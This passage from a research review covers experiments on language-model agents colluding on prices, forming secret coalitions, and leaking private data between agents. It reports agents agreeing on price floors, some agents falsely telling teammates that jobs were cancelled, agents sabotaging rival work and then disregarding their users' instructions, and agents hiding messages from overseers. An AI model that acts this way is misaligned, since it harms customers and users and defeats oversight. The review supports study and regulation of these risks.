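The response is in the right direction but too weak to deter a price cut. Suppose both sellers charge the monopoly price and one cuts to 1.66 for a single period, gaining about 7. If its competitor reacts as strongly as the average in the data, the seller that cut its price loses less than 3 in later profits. Perhaps the agents would react far more strongly to a large cut than to the small movements that make up most of the record. Forcing one agent's price down and watching the other, as in the test from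 the first section, would show this directly, but the figures here come from prices the agents chose. Without that test, we can't tell whether these prices meet Harrington's definition of collusion or only the broader one.

### Sellers with unequal patience or data

Two copies of one model with one set of instructions are about as similar as competitors can be. Keppo and colleagues asked what happens when they differ, and started from a repeated game like the one in the previous section. Write $D$ for the profit from undercutting, $C$ for the profit from colluding and $N$ for the competitive profit. If the rival notices a cut with probability $\rho$, a seller will keep to the high price when

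$$\delta \ge \frac{D-C}{(D-C)+\rho\,(C-N)}.$$

With the two hotels' profits of 100, 50 and 0, the condition becomes $\delta \ge 1/(1+\rho)$. The Station needs a $\delta$ of at least 0.5 if the Harbour always notices, as before, and at least 0.67 if the Harbour notices half the time. Each hotel has to meet its own condition, so the arrangement ends if either hotel is impatient or can't see its rival's rates.

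The experiments used a freely downloadable DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters. The instructions stated each agent's discount factor, which was 0.95 for a patient agent and 0 for one that should care only about the current period. Each pairing had ten runs, and a run stopped once the prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 periods.

Two patient agents settled on a price 22 per cent above the competitive level, and two impatient ones settled almost exactly at that level. The price was 10 per cent above competitive when a patient agent faced an impatient one, and 7 per cent above when both were patient but only one could see the other's past prices. In a typical run of the latter case, the agent without the data kept its price at 1.60, and the other responded by undercutting it at 1.55.

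These results match the direction the model predicts, which is all that Keppo and colleagues claim. Taken literally, though, the model predicts no collusion in either case, because one seller has a $\delta$ or $\rho$ of 0. A guest who pays 110 euros instead of 122 is better off but still pays too much.

Pairing agents of different ability did not prevent collusion. A 32-billion-parameter agent and a 14-billion-parameter one took more than twice as long to settle as two equal agents, but they ended up at 21 per cent, practically the same level. The larger model held a fairly steady price early on, and the smaller one gradually learned to follow it.

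Most of the paper's evidence for its claim that collusion is fragile comes from this DeepSeek model. In a smaller check with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, two patient agents charged 57 per cent more than the competitive price. Unequal patience reduced this markup to 36 per cent (a price of 2.00) and unequal data reduced it to 42 per cent (2.09), but both prices are still above the monopoly price of 1.92.

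The equal pair's price of 2.31 was so high that each seller would earn only about 24 a period, hardly more than under competition. At 2.00, each would earn about 33. Making the GPT-5-mini agents unequal therefore helped customers somewhat, and probably helped the sellers too.

### Three, four and five sellers

Keppo and colleagues also increased the number of patient DeepSeek agents. Prices were 36 per cent above the competitive level with three agents, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. The lower prices with four and five agents fit the usual expectation that collusion gets harder as sellers are added, but the paper doesn't explain why three agents priced higher than two.

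Part of the answer is in how the percentages work. All of them compare prices with 1.47, which is the competitive price for two sellers. But when a market has more sellers, its competitive price falls, because each seller has more rivals to lose customers to. Its monopoly price rises, because with more products on offer fewer people give up and buy nothing. Lee calculates both prices for four sellers, and the same demand formula gives them for three and five:

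| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Agents' price | Above 1.47 | Above own competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% |

The three agents charged exactly the monopoly price for their market, 2.00. That is 8 cents higher than the monopoly price for two agents, which explains some of the difference between what the two groups charged, but not why three agents reached the monopoly price while two stayed below it. This may have been luck, since 2.00 is a round number and so an obvious price for several agents to settle on. One of the agents justified the price by saying that it matched what its competitors were charging.

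The correction matters more for the bottom of the table. On the corrected measure, four agents raised prices by about as much as two did. Five agents did not reach stable prices within 1,000 periods, and the figure for them is the lowest of their five final prices, which was still 15 per cent above the competitive level. Adding sellers did lower prices, but the 3 per cent figure understates how far above the competitive level prices stayed with five sellers.

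### What the agent gets to see

Suppose the Harbour's owner wants to save money by consulting the language model once a month instead of every day. The model could look at a summary of recent results and return a set of probabilities, such as 115 euros on half of all nights and 120 on the rest. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, compared arrangements like this with the one in Fish and colleagues' experiments. (Bichler was also the first author of the 2024 paper on simple learning programs such as UCB.)

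The experiments began with a harsher market, in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Competition should push prices down almost to cost, and most ordinary learning programs did end up there, although some needed millions of periods and UCB was the main exception. When two language-model agents set a price every period and saw the full record, including each other's prices, they kept prices so high that customers got only 15 per cent of the total gains from trade. When the agents saw only summaries of their own results and returned probabilities every 25 or 50 periods, customers got 95 per cent.

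The two arrangements differ in several ways at once, so the team went back to Calvano and co-authors' market and changed one thing at a time. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the monopoly price:

- Agents that saw everything and set one price each period were close to 1.
- Restricting them to 21 possible prices, or having them return probabilities, made no real difference.
- Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the score, and so did replacing the detailed history with a summary.
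- Hiding the price and summarising the history together lowered it further.
- With all the changes combined, including an update only every 50 periods, it was 0.13.

The form of the answer hardly matters compared with the information the agents see. Each version had only five runs and the results varied widely, so the effect sizes are rough. The agents' notes also suggest that the information matters. Agents that can't see the other hotel's rates look for rates that sell. Agents that saw detailed histories and rival prices wrote about the rival in at least 96 per cent of their notes, and agents that saw neither did so in at most 6 per cent.

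This agrees with the unequal-data result from Keppo and colleagues, but hiding prices isn't a dependable remedy. In one run in the harsher market, an agent with full information faced one that saw only its own results. The fully informed agent kept returning to a high price, and the other learned from its own sales that it could charge nearly as much and still win the customers. Cost was 0.10 and customers would pay at most 0.36, and prices averaged 0.26 in the final periods. The agent with less information took 71 per cent of the profit. Bichler and colleagues ran each of these mixed markets only once, so the results show that this can happen but not how often it does.

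The results also give new support to the old objection that competitors can exploit a program that prices high. One learning program used its rival's price to calculate what every alternative price would have earned. It priced just below the language model and took 71 per cent of the profit over 300 periods. After about 200 periods the language model stopped pricing high, and prices fell. Language models did well against slower programs, but mostly by undercutting them. A firm might therefore buy a language model for competitive reasons, and market prices might become high only after its rivals have bought one too.

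### Different language models in one market

Competing hotels may well buy pricing software built on different companies' models. Lee tested this with four sellers and low-cost models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with their step-by-step reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. Each market had four copies of one model, two copies each of two models, or one copy of each of the four models. Lee ran each of the 11 combinations 20 times, for 200 periods each time.

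The models differed widely even when each played only against copies of itself. Lee measured how much of the possible gain from collusion the sellers captured, with 0 per cent for competitive profits and 100 per cent for a monopolist's. Four Claude agents captured 79 per cent, far more than one would expect if four sellers were generally too many to collude. Four Gemini agents captured 72 per cent and four DeepSeek agents only 24 per cent. Four GPT agents captured nothing, because their prices drifted past the monopoly level until they had lost too many customers to profit from the higher prices. GPT-5-mini overshot in a similar way in the experiments by Keppo and colleagues.

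Mixing models did not reduce collusion on average. What mattered was which models were in the mixture:

- Markets with Gemini in them were more collusive than the single-model markets of their members would suggest, because Gemini opened at the highest price.
- Markets with Claude were less collusive, because Claude opened lower and followed its rivals down.
- Two GPT agents out of four were enough to stop any market from settling.
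- Only the market with one of each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market.

In the mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, then Claude, then Gemini, then GPT. Gemini kept the price up while the others followed at a few cents less. Once a market had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only about one time in five. As with GPT-4, this looks more like tolerance than punishment. A hotel whose agent behaved like Gemini would help its competitors by keeping the price up and rarely responding when they undercut it.

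Other work on pairs of different models has found similar results. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and co-authors (2026) in which agents using models from different companies colluded about as much as agents using models from the same company. The experiment builds on work by Lin and co-authors (2024), in which two agents, each running a firm, chose how much of two goods to produce instead of setting prices. Each firm could make one of the goods more cheaply than its rival. The firms divided the market without exchanging messages, and each withdrew from the good that its rival made more cheaply.

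Market division of this kind is harder to judge than a high price, because some specialisation is efficient and even competing firms would produce more of what they make cheaply. Specialisation becomes harmful when a firm stops producing the other good altogether, because its rival then has a monopoly in it. If the Harbour stops serving conferences and the Station stops serving families, each may well be concentrating on what it does best, but conference guests and families are each left with only one hotel.

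### Telling agents not to collude

The owner of a language model agent can try instructing it not to collude. Keppo and colleagues added an instruction to avoid collusion to GPT-5-mini's prompt, without explaining how to do so. Two patient agents then charged 1.04 instead of 2.31, which is just above cost and far below the competitive price of 1.47. Most of the other pairings had similar results.

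No firm would keep an agent that prices this way, even though the result looks like a success. At that price each seller earns about 2 a period, compared with 22 under ordinary competition. The agents seem to have treated any profit margin as suspicious, and did not learn to compete sensibly. A firm that gave its own agent this instruction would also have no assurance that its rival had done the same, and an outsider would find it hard to check either firm.

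The effect also does not seem to carry over to other settings. In Bracale Syrnikov and co-authors' experiment, which also included a GPT-5 Mini agent, a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but an external enforcement mechanism did. Firms in that market chose quantities instead of prices, and a firm could go along with dividing the market by producing less of something. An agent might not recognise that as what it was told to avoid.

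Telling agents to value the future less also does not reliably change their prices. When Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 that earlier profits are always preferable to later ones, the average price stayed at 1.69 and the agents wrote about price wars more often than before. An explicit discount factor of 0 did change DeepSeek's prices. The instruction to GPT-4 may have been too vague, or it may have drawn the agents' attention to the future.

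### Robust or fragile?

Fish and colleagues describe high pricing by language models as robust, and Keppo and colleagues describe it as fragile, but these descriptions partly refer to different changes in the experiments. Fish and colleagues varied the demand, the wording and the model generation while keeping the two agents fairly similar, whereas Keppo and colleagues varied how the agents differed from each other.

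Where the two claims conflict, the evidence favours robustness, at least in the sense that customers usually overpay. Unequal patience and unequal data lowered prices, but not to competitive levels, and with GPT-5-mini prices stayed above the monopoly level. Lee found that mixing models didn't help on average, so a policy that relied on firms buying different software would depend on the weakest of these effects. Limiting what agents know about their rivals has more support because two teams independently found a large effect, although there are exceptions.

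But a model can consistently price high without being able to collude reliably. Some models priced above the monopoly level, and others let a rival take most of the profit. Owners have more reason to change an agent or its instructions when it loses them money this way than when it earns near-monopoly profits, so over time the harmful cases might be the ones that remain. This is a guess, because none of the experiments let owners choose and replace agents along the way.

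Several of these experiments also rely on the same market, which may limit what we can conclude from them. Fish and colleagues, Keppo and colleagues and Lee all used the same demand formula with the same basic numbers, as did part of the work by Bichler and colleagues. Those numbers appear in many published papers, which may be in the language models' training data. Keppo and colleagues used different numbers when they tested whether their model could solve a single pricing problem, so that it couldn't rely on memorized answers, but used the familiar ones in their main experiments. Fish and colleagues multiplied all prices by 1, 3.2 or 10 in different runs, which reduces the concern about memorization. The low bids in the auction and the high prices in the harsher market also suggest that memorization isn't the whole explanation.

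### Demand, entry and supervision

Real demand would make it much harder for a seller to interpret what its competitor is doing. The random changes in demand that Fish and colleagues tried would move a seller's sales at the monopoly price by only about 5 per cent, while a rival's price cut to 1.66 would reduce them by about 40 per cent. The agents could also see each other's prices, so the experiment doesn't test the problem that Green and Porter studied, in which firms can't tell a rival's secret price cut from a fall in demand. Bichler and colleagues add that real sellers have limited stock, several products, and customers who search and differ from one another. The overall effect on prices isn't obvious. Confusion might lead agents into price wars, or it might make them slower to notice that undercutting is profitable.

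Entry is missing too. The number of sellers stays the same throughout every run, however high the price goes. On the hotels' street, a rate of 130 euros might persuade somebody to open a third hotel, or to let out spare rooms at 115. Keppo and colleagues' markets with three, four and five sellers don't answer this, because all the sellers were there from the beginning. A newcomer would face agents that already had a long record of high prices, and they might undercut it or simply welcome it to the arrangement. (Field studies of pricing software, which come later, deal with real entry and real customers, but mostly with older kinds of program.)

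Finally, nobody supervises these agents. A real manager could reject a price or notice that the hotel was half empty, but might also be the one who prefers 130. Even a careful manager would have trouble finding out what the agent was doing. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant into collusion, it said it wouldn't and that such coordination is illegal in many places. Reading the agent's plans wouldn't necessarily help either, since 100 sentences picked at random from the GPT-4 agents' files would probably contain no mention of a price war.

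## Experiments in which agents can talk

When agents can't message each other, researchers have to infer collusion from prices. Agents that can message each other often agree to collude in writing, sometimes in the first round. Such an agreement is easy to find, but it doesn't show whether the agents kept to it or whether prices would have been lower without the messages.

### Price floors by the third round

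Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight sellers. Each agent paid the same wholesale price and had to maximise its own profit. The agents could also message one another on a private channel. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niches. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

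That is fast for so many sellers. On the hotels' street, eight hotels would need a discount factor of at least 0.875 to hold a high rate, compared with 0.5 for two. The five silent agents that Keppo and colleagues tested hadn't reached stable prices after 1,000 periods. The two markets differ, so the comparison is loose.

Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents, but they could still see a public board with everyone's listings. They used it to match each other's prices to the penny, which Anthropic also counts as collusion.

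Identical prices don't prove collusion. Competing sellers with identical costs and similar goods also tend to end up at the same price, because few people buy from the more expensive one. If the wholesale price is 10, customers get a good deal when every listing is 10.01 but not when every listing is 14.00. Anthropic reports neither the prices nor the number of games, so its results don't show whether prices fell once the agents could no longer exchange messages.

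Price matching can keep prices high, because a cut attracts few extra guests if a rival matches it within minutes. But copies of one model may also choose the same price because they tend to produce similar outputs. When Anthropic started 30 agents together on a software project, 18 of them gave their working copy of the code the same name.

This similarity can also undermine cooperation. Anthropic ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but all lose if everyone does. Although the agents could communicate, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which ruined their rewards.

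In another experiment, communication did settle a conflict, though sometimes against the users' interests. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. They began by sabotaging each other's work. With one of the newer models, Mythos 5, 98 per cent of 120 runs ended in a truce. In several of those runs, the agents held a speed contest between the languages, and the losers stopped following their users' instructions.

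### An auction with a chat channel

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports how often agents try to form cartels. It is not peer-reviewed, so its figures warrant more caution than most of those above.

Each game had three buyers and three sellers, all played by language models, and lasted eight rounds. In each round, buyers submitted sealed bids and sellers submitted sealed asking prices. A matched pair traded at the midpoint of their offers, so a seller asking 40 and a buyer bidding 64 would trade at 52. The agents could see past trades but not their competitors' current offers.

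Each agent's instructions were to maximise its total profit over the session. They compared the message channel to WhatsApp and explained how to use it, but not what it was for. An agent could write privately to any buyer or seller who accepted messages, or stay silent by sending an empty message.

Another language model, OpenAI's o3, then scored the conduct in the logs out of 10 for "illegality". The table gives the share of games that scored 7 or more.

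| Developer | Share of games scored 7 or more, by model |
|---|---|
| xAI | 75% (Grok 4), 30% (Grok 3 Mini), 19% (Grok 3) |
| DeepSeek | 71% (R1), 26% (V3) |
| OpenAI | 62% (o4-mini), 51% (o3), 23% (GPT-4o) |
| Alibaba | 57% (Qwen-3 235B) |
| Mistral | 47% (Medium 3) |
| Google | 39% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Anthropic | 36% (Claude Opus 4), 32% (Claude Sonnet 4) |

xAI made both the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring models. Models that reason step by step before answering mostly scored higher than non-reasoning models from the same company. R1 scored far above V3, and o3 and o4-mini scored well above GPT-4o. But reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because Grok 3 Mini scored only 30 per cent with its reasoning set to high.

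Many of the schemes were simple price floors, but others gave sellers different roles. In one game, an o4-mini agent said it would ask 79 and told the other sellers to ask 80 or more, so that its offer would find a buyer. The sellers would rotate in the next round. Agents would find it hard to propose this rotation through prices alone, because a rival that sees an offer of 79 can't tell that its turn comes next.

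The score measures what agents wrote, not what customers paid, and the post gives no competitive price to compare the trades with. o3 judged every game, including its own. The same game number sometimes appears under two models, which suggests that models from different companies played together. One quotation appears almost word for word under both Qwen-3 and Grok 3. The percentages for individual models may therefore depend on which other models were in the game, or on which agent the judge credited with a message.

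The instructions may also have raised the scores by telling each agent that it was solely an execution algorithm and that another system handled risk checks. A model that might otherwise have considered competition law could have treated it as another system's responsibility.

In another set of games, sellers could not message other sellers, and buyers could not message other buyers. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* gives examples from these games but no rates. In one example, a DeepSeek R1 seller told a buyer to bid 50 while the seller asked 14, so that they would trade at 32. The extreme offers put the pair ahead of everyone else, and the midpoint rule still gave them that price.

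The judge called this textbook collusion, but the harm differs from that of a price floor. Buyers and sellers normally agree on prices, but this pair harms competitors by shutting them out of a sealed auction. The buyer may even get a bargain.

### When teammates share a secret channel

The agents in both of those studies were trading for themselves. *Colosseum*, first released in February 2026, tests agents that are supposed to work as a team. They act for hospital departments scheduling patients, for software engineers dividing up work, or for people arranging meetings. The agents exchange messages over several rounds, and then each commits to an action. Because every task has an explicit scoring rule, the researchers can measure how far the outcome falls short of the best one the team could have reached, a gap they call regret.

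Suppose the Harbour runs four agents of its own, A, B, C and D, and has six jobs worth 9, 8, 7, 6, 2 and 1 points. Each agent can do one job, and an agent that picks a job another agent has taken earns nothing. The best possible total is 9 + 8 + 7 + 6 = 30. A and B have a private channel. They take the jobs worth 9 and 8, and falsely tell C and D that the jobs worth 7 and 6 have been cancelled. C and D act on this and take the jobs worth 2 and 1. The total is 20, so the team's regret is 10.

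That figure shows how much the hotel lost but not who gained. For this, the researchers calculate each agent's own regret, which is the most it could have earned by changing only its own choice, minus what it did earn. A and B couldn't have done better, so theirs is 0. C could have switched from 2 to 7, for a regret of 5, and D from 1 to 7, for a regret of 6. Coalition advantage is the difference between the two averages:

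$$\text{coalition advantage} = \frac{5+6}{2} - \frac{0+0}{2} = 5.5.$$

A positive number means that the outsiders missed better options than the members did. The researchers compare this number with the one for the same kind of team when it has only a public channel. If the number for that team were 1, the secret channel would have added 4.5.

The measure can miss favouritism. If A and B take the jobs worth 9 and 8 and leave the jobs worth 7 and 6 to the others, no agent could improve by switching to a free job. Everyone's regret is therefore 0, and so is the coalition advantage, even though A and B have 17 points and the others have 13. The hotel has lost nothing here, so perhaps this shouldn't concern it, but the favouritism would matter more if the four agents worked for different people.

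*Colosseum* tested 19 models this way. Coalition advantage rose in 11 of them when the two agents had the secret channel but no instruction to collude, and in 15 when the researchers told them to maximise their joint reward.

The claim that most models are inclined to collude when they get a secret channel is based on the 11 models. This count is weak evidence because it includes any rise above zero, however small, and because 11 or more of the 19 models would show a rise about one time in three even if the channel had no effect. The effect of the instruction is much more convincing, since 15 or more models would show a rise by chance only about one time in a hundred.

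### Plans and actions

The researchers also had a language model score the messages for collusion from 0 to 5, and checked its scores against human judgements. Without the instruction, only 2 of the 19 models scored at least one point higher than with the public channel alone, compared with 15 when the instruction was included.

The agents' messages were a poor predictor of their actions. Across the 19 models, the correlation between message scores and coalition advantage was about −0.24 without the instruction and −0.14 with it. With so few models, neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. Some agents planned to collude but then chose ordinary actions, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". Others gained an advantage while their messages looked harmless.

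An agent may fail to carry out a plan simply because it coordinates badly or has no useful action available. In the hospital task, coalitions succeeded more often when they included the agent that distributed supplies. Coalitions of ordinary departments often had little effect because they didn't control much. On the hotels' street, the booking service's agent has the most power because both hotels and all the guests depend on it.

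Results are harder to interpret when agents gain an advantage but their messages look harmless. In one message from a secret channel, an agent that hasn't been told to collude claims a job on a poster and suggests that its partner take another to avoid duplicates, as a good teammate would. Two agents with an extra channel may make fewer mistakes than the rest just because they can talk more, and *Colosseum* acknowledges that it can't fully separate this effect from that of secrecy. When agents are told to collude, their messages look different. In one, the partners agree to keep nudging the others towards the posters so the two of them can avoid the heavy work.

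More aggressive prompts and tactics didn't necessarily help the coalition. A plain request to maximise joint reward raised coalition advantage more than prompts that encouraged deception and manipulation. Claiming authority over the other agents, or offering them favours, sometimes more than doubled the coalition's own regret, because its members chose the same task. Presenting a bad choice as helpful advice worked most consistently.

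### Written rules and enforced penalties

Two of the remedies tested in *Colosseum*, auditing the secret channel and checking agents' claims against shared records, significantly reduced collusion. Both depend on one operator being able to see the whole system, but a regulator facing two separate firms usually sees only what they do in the market.

In the experiment that Lee described, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026, *Institutional AI*) tested remedies that rely on this public information. The firms couldn't message each other, so the experiment doesn't show how either remedy would work against a cartel whose members communicate.

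Two firms competed in a Cournot market, where each chose how much to make of two goods and prices fell as total output rose. Each firm could make one good for 40 and the other for 50, with the costs reversed for its rival. The experiment replicates an earlier one by Lin and co-authors, in which the price of each good was 100 minus half the total quantity.

With those numbers, a competing firm makes about 47 units of its cheap good and 27 of the other, and earns about 1,444 a round. If each firm makes only its cheap good and sells 60 units as a monopolist, it earns 1,800. Dividing the market therefore earns each firm about 356 more a round and raises the price customers pay from 63 to 70.

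Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three sets of conditions:

- **No rules.** Each agent maximised its firm's long-run profit.
- **Rules in the prompt.** A notice prohibited collusion, market division and holding back output, and said that somebody might be monitoring the firm's decisions.
- **Enforced penalties.** A program watched the public record for signs such as high market shares, specialisation and synchronised changes in output. It issued warnings, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, and finally suspensions. Firms could earn relief by returning to normal conduct.

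The penalties are large compared with the gain. A 35 per cent fine on 1,800 is 630, so market division becomes unprofitable if the program imposes this fine in more than about 56 per cent of rounds. With a 100 per cent fine, 20 per cent of rounds is enough. The same condition applied to hidden collusion, which is profitable only if the gain exceeds the expected fine.

The team ran each condition 90 times, with three models playing against copies of themselves and against each other. They graded every run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion). A run counted as severe if a firm made more than about five times as much of one good as of the other. Under competition, the ratio is about 1.75.

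| | No rules | Rules in prompt | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Severe runs | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results, was 1.28 for penalties compared with no rules and 1.21 for penalties compared with the prompt. Researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. Penalties lowered the grade in all six pairings of models. Under the written rules, the average grade fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini.

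Enforcement clearly changed what the firms did, but it is less clear how much of the change came from the fines. The notices also contained each firm's current status and advice to diversify across goods, and agents under the prompt-only rules got no such feedback. A fourth condition, with the notices but no fines, would have separated the effect of the fines from that of the feedback.

The program also monitored the same specialisation and concentration that the researchers used to grade the runs. An agent that learned to keep those measures low would look less collusive whether or not customers were better off. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues raise this risk, and they don't report what happened to prices. The firms' total profit was about 16 per cent lower than with no rules, but the fines must account for some of that. The program imposed 427 fines, nearly five per run, which means many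 agents kept doing things they were fined for.

### Borrowing from cartel enforcement

Competition authorities have tools besides fines, and Idowu and colleagues consider how each might work on AI agents. Their paper is conceptual, so most of the proposals haven't been tested in an experiment like the one above.

Sanctions are the easiest tool to build. A platform can subtract from an agent's reward, cut off its communication or exclude it from valuable transactions. Idowu and colleagues cite an experiment by Chica and co-authors that penalized Q-learning programs for pricing above the market average. Collusion almost disappeared once the penalty was large enough.

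Deciding whom to punish is difficult. A developer can evade a ban on one model by changing one per cent of its parameters and releasing it under a new name. Fining the hotel instead of its agent avoids this problem, because the hotel stays the same whatever software it runs. But a fine may punish an owner for conduct she neither designed nor knew about.

Leniency turns members of a cartel against each other by letting the first one to confess escape punishment. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros by revealing a European price cartel, and the European Commission fined the other members in 2016. An agent could similarly hand over its logs in return for immunity.

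Idowu and colleagues describe a proposal by Banerjee (2023) to apply the idea directly to prices. Suppose the Station undercuts the Harbour at 130 and the Harbour retaliates. An authority would then top up the Station's income for as long as the retaliation lasts. If the top-up restores the 50 a night that the Station earned from colluding, the Station is better off cutting its rate, however patient it is. The Harbour can work this out too, so both hotels have a reason to cut first. If the proposal works, they return to 100 and the authority never has to pay.

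This would work well against collusion as Harrington defines it, because it removes the punishment that keeps the price high. It would not address high prices that don't depend on punishment. Gemini's agents in Lee's markets rarely responded when a rival undercut them, so there would have been little retaliation to insure against. Agents might also take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards, or file false reports about competitors. And an agent can only confess if it has some representation of what it did wrong, which a program that reached a high price by trial and error may not have.

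The move from people to AI agents helps monitoring most. Agents can leave complete records of their messages, tool calls and memory. An auditor can also rerun an episode without the messages to see whether the agents still coordinate, which a competition authority cannot do with human managers.

The records still need interpretation. Copies of one model often act alike without coordinating, as Anthropic's 18 identically named copies of the code show, so screening for matching behaviour will produce false alarms. Reading the messages isn't enough either, because language-model agents can exchange secrets in ordinary-looking text without an overseer noticing, as Motwani and colleagues showed in 2024. On a street with four deployers, an auditor would also need all four to share their logs.

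A platform could instead restrict what agents can send, such as only a date, a room type and a rate. This makes it harder to propose a price floor, but it also prevents useful agreements. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a shared system with limited capacity. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they flooded the system with requests. In one run, it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. A shared forum where the agents could agree on a queue might have prevented this, but agents could use a forum just as well to agree on prices.

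### What messages add

None of these studies isolates the effect of messages on prices. Anthropic comes closest, because it ran the pricing game with and without direct channels, but it doesn't report the prices. The auction study had no games entirely without communication. *Colosseum* compares teams with and without a secret channel, but all the teams also had a public one, and their task was to cooperate. In *Institutional AI*, the agents couldn't talk.

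To test the effect of communication properly, researchers would run the same models in the same market many times, vary only whether the agents could send messages, and report prices and profits for both conditions. The difference might be small in the market Fish and colleagues used. With one set of instructions, silent GPT-4 agents already earned close to monopoly profits, so messages could hardly have raised them further.

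Messages probably matter more where silent agents are bad at colluding. These cases include markets with many sellers, where Anthropic's agents needed only three rounds to agree on a price floor, and arrangements with unequal roles, like the rotation in the auction. Messages could also help sellers collude when they can't see each other's prices. Hiding the rival's price lowered prices considerably in the silent experiments by Bichler and colleagues, and Awaya and Krishna's theory predicts that communication helps most in this case.

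Even there, agents would have to exchange what they privately know, and most current models do this badly. In another experiment, Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options and divided the relevant facts among them. The facts that all four received pointed to the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. With most models, groups chose correctly in only 17 to 36 per cent of cases, even after discussion. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so in about 85 per cent, so this obstacle to a cartel may not last.

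## Measurements of private data leaking between agents

Agents may pass on facts that a task doesn't need, even when they fail to pool the ones it does. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent asks for a loan on behalf of a fictional man who is adopting a child. The agent tells the lender's agent five things the lender needs to know, but it also mentions the man's sobriety, although the lender's agent wasn't trying to trick anyone.

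### How joint work spreads data

An agent may pass on its whole context, meaning all the information it has when it writes a message. The traveller's assistant might forward everything, including the dialysis, instead of a short request for a room, because it can't tell in advance which details will matter and the booking agent will then have fewer questions. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a similar case in a healthcare workflow. A scheduling agent's appointment confirmation contained nothing improper, but its message to a verification agent included the patient's complete medical record.

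Memory can then keep the data longer than the task requires. The booking agent saves the traveller's request so it needn't ask her again, and days later another agent with access to that memory reads it for a different purpose. Neither step looks like a fault, because most people would want a booking service to remember their preferences.

Messages that are harmless on their own can also leak private data when combined. Suppose the assistant never mentions dialysis, but asks one agent for a room within ten minutes of a certain clinic, another for late check-out on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and a third about low-potassium breakfasts. Anyone who collects all three requests can guess the diagnosis. Sharma and colleagues mention separate work on this "mosaic effect", in which an outsider reconstructs a company's private facts from its research agent's searches.

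### Proper and improper flows

Contextual integrity, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, holds that sharing data violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the data came from. In Sharma and colleagues' example, a patient's medical data may properly go to a physician but not to a bank's loan officer. To judge whether sharing is appropriate, we need to know who sends the data, who receives it and in what role, what the task is, and whether the person the data is about could reasonably have expected it to be shared this way.

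For the traveller's assistant, this might give the following:

| Information | Proper flow | Improper flow |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of stay | To the booking agent and the hotels | To firms with no part in the booking |
| Name and card details | To the hotel she chooses | To every hotel whose rate the assistant compares |
| Where she needs to be | To the booking agent, as a street or district | To the booking agent, as the name of a kidney clinic |
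| Need for dialysis | To the clinic | To the booking agent or the hotels |
| Treatment times | To the clinic | To the hotels, which only need a request for late check-out |
| The most she would pay | To nobody | To the hotels' agents, which could then charge it |

Some details are harder to classify. If the traveller collapses in the lobby, the hotel's staff should probably be told about the dialysis. People also disagree about what is private. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-5 label each detail as proper or improper to share for each task from the viewpoints of three types of people, ranging from very protective of their privacy to unconcerned, and then combined the labels. These labels can't represent a detail that becomes proper to share during a conversation.

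### Seven pathways, three of them measured at scale

El Yagoubi and colleagues apply a simpler and stricter rule, counting a leak whenever a sensitive item appears in a channel where the task doesn't require it. They wrote 1,000 scenarios, 250 each in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario gives the agents 29 sensitive items, such as diagnoses or account numbers, but the task requires only three. Two experts in each field decided which items were required.

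In each run, one agent coordinated the task and another worked on it. A single agent also did the same task for comparison. The team used five models released in 2024 and obtained 4,979 usable runs. They list seven pathways by which data can escape, but they didn't test them all equally:

| Pathway | How they tested it | How often it leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Final outputs | All 4,979 runs | 27.2% |
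| Messages between agents | All 4,979 runs | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | All 4,979 runs | 46.7% |
| Inputs to tools | 100 scenarios per model | 62% to 86%, depending on the model |
| System logs | 100 scenarios per model | More often than tool inputs |
| Data returned by tools | Demonstration only | No rate |
| Files and stored records | Demonstration only | No rate |

The single agent leaked private data in 43.2 per cent of its final outputs, a higher rate than the two-agent pair's. El Yagoubi and colleagues acknowledge that the coordinator's more structured instructions may be one reason for the difference. But 68.9 per cent of the two-agent runs leaked somewhere when messages and memory are also counted. Every run with a leak in memory also had one in a message or the final output, so including memory did not raise this total.

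All five models leaked more in messages than in outputs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rates, at 28.1 per cent for messages and 3.3 per cent for outputs. Mistral Large had the highest, at 96.2 and 47.5 per cent.

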